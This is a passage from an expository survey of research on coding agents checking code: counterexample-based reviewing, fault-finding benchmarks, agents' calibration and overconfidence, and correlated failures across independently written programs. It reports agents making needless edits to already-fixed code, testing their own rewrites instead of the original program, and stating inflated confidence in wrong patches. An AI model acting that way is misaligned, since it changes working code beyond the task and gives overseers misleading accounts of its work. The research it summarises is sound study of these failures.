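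The final reward depends mainly on finding a counterexample. For a faulty program, the correct verdict is worth 0.05, a script that runs 0.05, a legal input 0.10, an input that breaks the program 0.75, and naming the right type of failure 0.05. A model that always answered "wrong" with a legal but harmless input would therefore average about 0.17, compared with 0.85 under the verdict-only reward.

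No such evidence exists for a correct program, so accepting one earns 1. A model could still guess "correct", but doing so every time would earn only 0.15. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 for each faulty program accepted. On the hard tier, this raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs accepted from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

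Two of ARBITER's counterexamples broke programs that had passed all the official tests. One program had to build an array that met minimum and maximum constraints, and it used 0 to mean "no constraint". But 0 was also a legal constraint, so a three-line input made it fail.

The other program contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. ARBITER first compared the program with a slow but simple solution on 2,000 random cases and found no difference, so it would have accepted the faulty program if it had stopped there. It then reread the code, identified the loop, and put all 200,000 cows in one group, which required 40 billion steps.

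ARBITER's verdicts can also help choose among attempts. Deng and colleagues had it review each program once or eight times, then picked at random from the programs it had accepted most often. They tested this on eight programs per LiveCodeBench problem, all written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. A random pick from all eight was correct 66.2% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 81.1%. One review per program raised accuracy to 76.8%, closing 71% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Eight reviews raised it to 79.5%, closing 89%.

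Eight reviews recovered 76% to 92% of the possible gain across all eight combinations of author, benchmark and pool size. Few rules for choosing among attempts come close to that. In these pools, ARBITER accepted 89% of the 30B model's correct programs and 3.6% of its wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds of correctness by about 24. On LiveCodeBench, a "yes" verdict from the untrained model multiplied the odds by 1.7.

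This result comes from a specialized model working on the kind of problem it was trained for. Contest problems have precise statements and strict rules about legal inputs, and many requests to coding agents have neither. The method also requires many agent sessions when the pool is large, since reviewing each of 64 programs eight times takes 512 sessions for a single problem.

### Thinking of the right input

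Breaking a program takes several steps, and a model can fail at any of them. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on each step separately, using 173 faulty programs for 76 contest problems. The faults are fairly subtle, since each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. Most involve a missed edge case, a wrong condition or an off-by-one error, similar to the fault in the meeting-room function that counts end times.

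The researchers told each model that the program was faulty and asked for a test that would expose the fault. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were legal, but only 63.8% were legal and made the faulty program differ from a correct one. Models that found such an input nearly always gave the right output, and 61.3% of the tests succeeded fully. The main difficulty was working out what might be wrong. The loss between a legal input and a revealing one was 2.7 times the loss from wrong expected outputs.

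This seems to contradict the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which models that saw faulty code often triggered the fault but expected the wrong output. A second part of *VIBEPASS* suggests why the results differ. When models had to decide for themselves whether the program was faulty, wrong expected outputs lowered their scores by 11 points, almost as much as inputs that didn't reveal the fault (12 points). A model that knows a program is faulty has less reason to base the expected output on the code.

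Without the hint, the models recognised only 71.4% of the programs as faulty, and backed that verdict with a working test for 49.9%. GPT-5.2-Codex, which recognised the most, missed 15%. All the programs were faulty, so the experiment can't show how many correct programs the models would have rejected. When told about the fault, the models exposed only 33.6% of the faults they had missed, compared with 71.2% of those in programs they had recognised as faulty.

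The models that were better at writing programs were not always better at exposing faults in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems but exposed 68.8% of the faults when told that the programs were faulty, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% and exposed 79.8%.

Finding a counterexample also did little to help models repair programs. Models that were told only that a program was faulty fixed 47.6% of the programs, while those that first wrote their own test fixed 41.6%. When the self-written test did expose the fault, the success rate was 64.2%, only slightly above the 63.9% achieved with no test, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that such tests are valuable.

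### Finding faults that aren't there

Current models miss very few faults in short, simple programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six companies judge small Python and Java functions. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty functions. They rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix any fault.

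Many of those rejections were justified. Counterexamples showed that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs were faulty, often only for very large numbers or other unusual inputs. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates may be slightly too low, because the search for faults concentrated on programs the models had rejected. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the earlier study that Farrag repeated, reported corresponding averages of 41.9% and 60.7%, with older models and uncorrected labels.

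Farrag also gave 300 of the programs to a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, which could run code. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%), though some of those 26 may be mislabelled. According to the logs, the agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that. A successful run therefore showed that the rewrite worked but did not test the suspected fault in the original. The prompt asked for a fix, which may have encouraged this. Deng and colleagues' instructions to ARBITER forbid judging a rewritten version.

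In a real project, an agent that sees faults in working code will change it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* with a benchmark, FixedBench. They took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the official fix for each, then gave the agent the issue as if it were still open. The right response is to leave the code alone, although the agent may add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

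Instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| the issue alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| reproduce the problem; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

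Telling an agent to check first didn't help by itself. In its session records, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), but under the third it often edited the code anyway. So a needless edit doesn't always mean that the agent misjudged the program. It may have known that the code worked but assumed that the task still called for a change. More reasoning made little difference, as GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest.

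Telling the agent to verify first also made it more likely to leave faulty code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 further cases in which a weaker model had already applied a patch that didn't work. Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when it received only the issue, and in 81.3% when told to verify first. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Under the verify-first instruction, Sonnet repaired only 6.0% of the cases and GPT-5.4 mini only 2.9%. A partial fix may well make the example in the issue work while other inputs still fail, so an agent that reruns only that example can miss the remaining fault.

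### Judging one's own code

Most of these experiments mix programs from many authors, so they measure how well a model judges programs in general rather than its own. Deng and colleagues don't break down the USACO-Judge results by author, but they give figures for programs that two models wrote and revised with ARBITER's help. ARBITER accepted 2.65% of the faulty programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model it was trained from, and 9.68% of those by GPT-OSS-120B. One would expect the opposite if a model were especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. But GPT-OSS-120B's remaining faults may have been harder to spot, since 68.6% of its programs were correct, against 46.2% of Qwen's.

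Older evidence suggests that models favor their own code slightly, if at all. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 overrated its own Java functions slightly more than other models' functions, while four other fairly reliable judges did not. A model can also prefer its own code for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's. The remaining difference largely disappeared once the researchers removed surface features such as explanatory comments.

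The bias looks more serious outside programming. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and checking their own answers improved results least. One explanation the researchers offer is that such models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check may repeat the first. Qwen3 models visibly checked their work in 96% of their answers.

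### Predicting a run instead of making one

A model can also look for faults by working out what a program would do, line by line, without running it. This could be useful when a run takes hours or the necessary software isn't available. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to do this. They recorded how the variables changed during millions of real runs, had another model turn the records into ordinary language, and trained on the descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of a program's output.

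Before training on both solving problems and predicting outputs, Meta's open model CWM correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time on one set of contest problems and 68.6% on another. After that training, it reached 80.2% and 86.5%. A model can evidently learn to trace its own code quite well, including faulty code.

Maimon and colleagues then let the model use its predictions to revise its programs. The model predicted each program's output on the example tests published with the problem, compared it with the expected output, and either submitted the program or changed it. On the first set of problems, the success rate rose from 57.8% for the initial programs to 63.2% for the final ones. The model repaired 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%. A version of the method that ran the tests did slightly better, at 65.3%.

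The training was essential. When the researchers put the original CWM and Qwen3-32B through the same procedure, single-attempt success rates fell by between 4.8 and 20.1 points, because the models often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback. Even the trained model has trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. The model's predictions replaced running the program, but the expected outputs still came from the problem statement.

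## Does an agent's confidence track its success?

A coding agent that submits a patch can also state how likely the patch is to be correct. A team could then merge patches rated 95% and have a person review those rated 50%, which would save a lot of reviewing. This only works if correct patches get higher ratings than incorrect ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 70 of them correct, and gives each one a 70% chance of being correct. Its calibration is perfect, because the stated probability matches the success rate. But it has no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong patches the same rating, which makes the ratings useless for finding the 30 wrong ones. Another agent might rate all its correct patches at 99% and all its wrong ones at 95%. Its calibration is terrible, because every patch rated 95% is wrong, but its discrimination is perfect.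 Anyone who knew the agent's record could separate the correct patches from the wrong ones with a cutoff of 97%.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting patches into groups with similar ratings. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ patches, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average rating in } b - \text{success rate in } b\bigr|.$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to grasp. Draw one correct and one wrong patch at random, and call their ratings $C^+$ and $C^-$. Then

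$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-),$$

which is the chance that the correct patch has the higher rating, with ties counting half. Say an agent rates three correct patches at 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 85% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs, the correct patch wins three and ties one, so AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

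AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Subtracting 20 points from every rating can greatly improve an overconfident agent's calibration without changing its AUROC.

### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The fixes are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all the tasks, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read files, search the code and look at its history, but couldn't run anything.

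Before the run, the assessor saw only the issue and the repository. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record of the run so far. After the run, it saw the finished patch, and in one version of this review it had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | After looking for bugs | AUROC before / after / looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
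| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

The confidence estimates that agents gave after finishing their work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high and barely distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100% whether or not the patch was correct.

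For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, even though the assessor could then see the patch. The differences are well within the noise, but one case suggests how a patch might mislead an assessor. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the assessor pointed out that the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium setting, and gave a 45% chance of success. After reading a plausible but incorrect patch, it gave 82%.

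The agents became less confident as they worked. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% when it reviewed the finished patch. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell whether or not the run later succeeded, and the averages for successful and failing runs stayed within 5 points. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes (by 46 points, against 38 on the failures). Its calibration error was lowest at the halfway point, at 0.19, apparently because its falling confidence was then close to the true success rate, but its AUROC at that point was near chance, at 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

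### Does looking for bugs add information?

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points. Sometimes the estimate clearly fell because the reviewer had found a bug. One incorrect patch for the book catalogue Open Library was supposed to make an identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched the style of the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

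But telling a model to look for bugs could also just lower its estimates for every patch. When most patches are wrong, this improves calibration even if the estimates don't separate correct patches from wrong ones any better. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for correct and wrong patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for wrong ones, so the prompt lowered both almost equally. Platt scaling, a standard formula that adjusts ratings using known outcomes, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

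For the other two models, the estimates fell further for wrong patches than for correct ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude), which suggests that the search found some real faults. With so few tasks, neither difference is statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Deciding which patches to review

Across the three models, 28 of every 100 patches were correct. The ordinary reviews rated 72% of the wrong patches at 0.7 or higher. If a team merges every patch with such a rating, it merges about 52 wrong patches (0.72 × 72) out of every 100 reviewed. Even if all 28 correct patches also score 0.7 or higher, only 35% of the merged patches are correct, compared with 28% if the team merges everything without review.

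With the bug-finding prompt, 45% of the wrong patches still received a confidence of at least 0.7. If every patch at or above that threshold were merged, about 32 wrong patches would be merged, and at best slightly under half of the merged patches would be correct.

Better calibration alone doesn't help a team decide which patches to review first if the agent's ratings barely distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Using past results to correct such ratings would move nearly all of them close to 28%, the overall success rate. The corrected ratings would be accurate on average, and they would give the team good reason to review every patch before merging it.

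The overconfidence in these results is much more certain than the exact AUROC values. After the work, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so either model may have a modest ability to tell its correct patches from its incorrect ones. The labels are also imperfect, since OpenAI's automated audit marked 27.4% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks as broken. Even if every such task had wrongly rejected a correct patch, the true success rates would be about 62%, 49% and 54%, still below the predicted 73%, 77% and 61%, though not by very much for GPT and Claude. All three models have since been replaced, and a reviewer that can't run code lacks an obvious way to check a patch.

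### Asking the agent itself

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (commands or pieces of code to run) per task. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, then gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

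All ten models were overconfident. Only four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) were significantly better at the end than after the first call at telling apart the tasks they would solve and those they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first their confidence rose mainly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved AUROC, but later it also rose on tasks they went on to fail.

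In the other study, confidence fell instead. A separate assessor in that study read an unfinished run and had to consider whether the agent seemed confused, while the agent in this study judged its own progress. That may explain the opposite results, but the models and tasks also differed.

A second experiment shows what overconfidence costs. A model received nine offers in a row to solve a programming task, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. Half the tasks were within its ability. If it accepts a share $h$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

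$$\frac{h - f}{2} \text{ dollars}.$$

A model that accepts every offer earns nothing, however good its discrimination, because $h$ and $f$ are both 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses, and by the fifth offer it accepted only about half the time. Its profit rose although its AUROC didn't improve, so it was using discrimination it already had by being more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

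### Later models

More recent results look better at first. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on 306 of the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks. Other models then read the full record of each run and estimated the chance that it had succeeded.

| How the estimate was made | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
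| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Probability a separate model gives the text of the agent's last action | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Confidence graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Confidence graph, Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The models that were simply asked for their confidence had about half the calibration error seen in the SWE-bench Pro reviews. Much of that improvement may come from the tasks being easier. The agents succeeded 73% of the time here, so a reviewer that always answered 90% would be off by 17 points, compared with 62 on the SWE-bench Pro patches. AUROC doesn't benefit from easier tasks in this way, and it is only a little higher here than on SWE-bench Pro.

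The estimates in the third row resemble those of the invented agent that rated everything at 70%. They stayed near the overall success rate and were slightly worse than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

King and colleagues propose a method called the confidence graph. A model splits the claim "the agent completed the task" into smaller ones, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "nothing else broke", finds the evidence for each in the record, and rates them separately. The final estimate is the product of the ratings. Five claims rated at 90% each give 59%, so multiplication alone lowers optimistic estimates, which may explain much of the improvement in calibration. Discrimination improved with GPT-5.6 Sol but got worse with Qwen. On runs by Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54.

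Newer models can be overconfident or underconfident. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then guess their own scores on the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, predicting scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low, predicting 86% for runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But when rebuilding PHP, both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed around 70%, and their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

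Another weakness of AUROC across many tasks is that a model can do fairly well by recognising hard tasks, without judging the patch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) removed this cue by pairing each wrong implementation with a correct one of the same request by the same model. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 implementations. The models could write and run tests, and they gave verdicts instead of probabilities.

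Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and about 92% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, accepting about 40% of the wrong implementations and 42% of the correct ones. For yes/no verdicts, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of correct implementations accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted, which gives about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.49 and 0.54 for the other nine. In at least 94% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code, so being unable to run code can't be the main reason read-only reviewers did poorly.

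The wrong implementations were hard cases, because an agent had already submitted each one as finished. Signals other than stated confidence are also available, and short, self-contained programs are easier to judge. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that agreement among ten programs for the same LiveCodeBench problem predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, and the paper's own method did better.

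### Uncertainty over many steps

An agent's run may contain dozens of steps. If each of 30 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 55%. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore estimates success from the whole run, using the probabilities the agent's model assigned to its tokens at each step. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested three other families of methods, designed for single answers, on agents that use tools and found the results useful but uneven.

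Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, replace the agent's unavailable token probabilities with those a small open model assigns when it reads the agent's output. They summarise the logarithms of these probabilities and two similar measures separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands, because commands are normally much more predictable. A simple statistical model then uses these summaries to predict whether the next command will run without an error. On SWE-bench Verified, this method reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.82 for the approach that needs the agent's token probabilities.

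This is much better discrimination than in any of the SWE-bench results above, but predicting whether a command will fail is easier than predicting whether a program is correct. A meeting-room function that returns 2 instead of 1 is wrong but still runs without an error. When Grotov and Malykh used the predictions to stop risky commands and make the agent plan again, the share of commands that failed dropped from 21% to 15% and token use fell by 14%. The share of tasks solved also dropped, from 49% to 44%.

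In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues report that having agents retry uncertain steps raised success rates by as much as 15.6 points across GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, though runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts themselves. By contrast, the small models tested by Rakasi and colleagues did worse when they regenerated whole programs because uncertainty was high.

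## Why do code and checks from one model fail together?

When a self-written test misses a fault because it expects the wrong output, the program and the test have made the same mistake on the same input. If the program and the test were each wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, both would be wrong on only 1%. Engineers relied on this kind of calculation long before language models, for programs written by different people, and it turned out to be far too optimistic.

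They used it to justify N-version programming, in which N teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Some systems in service used two programs instead. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected the system if they differed by too much. A railway control system near Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Some advocates also wanted to use a second version as a pseudo-oracle during testing. These uses all depend on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

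### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference version.

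Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The actual count is about 100 standard deviations higher.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they thought that none of the common faults arose because it was unclear.

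Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In 1990 Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before the 200 tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The critics' own specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. The critics had also counted identical faults instead of checking whether programs failed on the same inputs. Quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, can cause failures on the same input.

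A NASA experiment best answers the complaint about method. Its 20 programs came from a process close to the critics' own, and they didn't fail independently either. The objection to using students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson mention only one case against it, in which the program of a participant with more than ten years' experience failed together with that of a student who had none. They claimed only that independence did not hold for this particular program.

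Another study by Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made versions fail together. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest a reason: if many programmers are likely to make a mistake, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too.

### Why separate work still fails together

Programmers who never communicate can still fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. Imagine a large population of programmers who could write the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose version would fail on input $x$. Now pick two of them at random. Because they work separately, the chance that both versions fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

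$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \bigl(E[\theta(X)]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

If the failures were independent, we would expect the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is never negative.

Suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 10% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail on 1% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%. The 4-point difference is the variance in failure probability across inputs. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 10% to 50%. The failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult.

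When versions tend to fail on the same inputs, a system can need many more of them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, an average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, while the hardest cause a tenth of versions to fail. A majority vote then needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if versions failed independently. Adding versions can even make the vote less reliable. On an input where 60% of versions fail, a majority vote among three versions is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong 68% of the time.

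### One model as programmer and tester

The same formula applies to a language model if many separate sessions of the model replace the population of programmers. Then $\theta(x)$ is the share of sessions in which the model gets input $x$ wrong, whether it is writing the program or working out the expected output for a test. With the numbers above, the model gets 90% of inputs right. But when a test uses an input on which the program fails, the expected output is right only half the time. If the expected output is wrong too, the test may still fail because the two wrong outputs differ, but when the output is yes or no, they must match and the test passes.

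That calculation covers inputs that are hard even for someone who understands the specification, such as three points that form a 180-degree angle. It assumes that the program and the test were written separately. An agent that writes both in one session breaks this assumption in two ways.

One reason is that the model can misread the specification the same way when writing both. Suppose a model misreads the rule about meeting end times in 30% of sessions. If it writes the program and the test in the same session, it will normally use the same reading for both, so nearly every wrong program will come with a wrong test. If a new session writes the test from the specification alone, only 30% of the wrong programs will get a wrong test. But if the wording is so misleading that the model misreads it in 90% of sessions, 90% of the wrong programs will get a wrong test even from a new session.

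The other cause is the earlier code in the context. A model that would have worked out the right answer from the specification may instead take its answer from the program. This probably explains much of the difference in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, where tests written after faulty code caught 14% of the faults and tests written from the description caught 25%.

A fresh context removes the influence of earlier code and helps with misreadings that vary from session to session, but not with misreadings the model makes almost every time or inputs that are hard for it in every session.

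### The experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked each combination for a version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. The table compares the two experiments. Its values for independent groups of three are rough calculations from the published figures.

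| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of three versions with a majority vote | about 40 | 131 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting reduced their average number of failures by a factor of only about 3, compared with about 17 for the students. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three agent programs, 11,844 never failed, so the other groups account for all the failures in the average.

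These totals are close to what we would see if about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 420 or so inputs and failures hardly overlapped otherwise. A group with at least two of those 18 would fail on all of these inputs, and any other group on almost none. The real pattern must be messier, but Ron and colleagues do report that a small number of recurring bugs caused the failures, across different agents and programming languages. A team that built only three versions could not easily tell which kind of group it had. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly note in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting helped on average with the students' programs, but that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

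Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson found no such problem in essentially the same document. This is possibly because Knight and Leveson's students could email questions, and everyone received the answer if a question revealed a general flaw. The agents had only the document, some examples and a short prompt.

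An unclear specification can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail together on precisely stated problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from twelve models for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. For two programs that fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of a problem's $T$ tests, independence predicts

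$$\frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

shared failures. Two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should therefore share one failure on average. Programs from different models shared far more than this, and programs from the same model overlapped more still.

A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and for five programs from the same model it was below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model. The researchers' baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, so part of the overlap in failures comes from differences in difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The researchers analysed ordinary and edge-case tests separately to limit this, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty.

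### A different checker or a stronger one

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a 1989 paper by Littlewood and Miller, extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that come from different methods. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, the chance that both fail becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

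A is the model that writes the program, and B is the model that works out the expected outputs. The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. The next table continues the example in which A fails half the time on 20% of inputs.

| Who works out the expected outputs | Wrong on all inputs | Both wrong | Right where the program is wrong |
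|---|---|---|---|
| the same model in a new session | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| an equally good model whose hard inputs are unrelated | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| a stronger model that errs on a tenth of the same hard inputs | 2% | 1% | 90% |
| an equally good model with no hard inputs in common | 10% | 0% | 100% |

A checker can therefore help if it is different from the model that wrote the code or better than it. A model from another company isn't necessarily either, since it may have learned from much of the same text.

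Sion and April compared a new session with a different model on three small web services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its own tests. The researchers then counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests would catch.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the session that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new session, specification only | 90.6% |
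| Claude Sonnet 5.5, new session, specification first and then the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then the program | 85.1% |

The new session did better mainly because it tested interactions that the original session had not. In the documents service, for example, a client can attach a key to a payment so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The program correctly tied this key to the user, but the original tests missed a planted fault that tied it to the login session instead.

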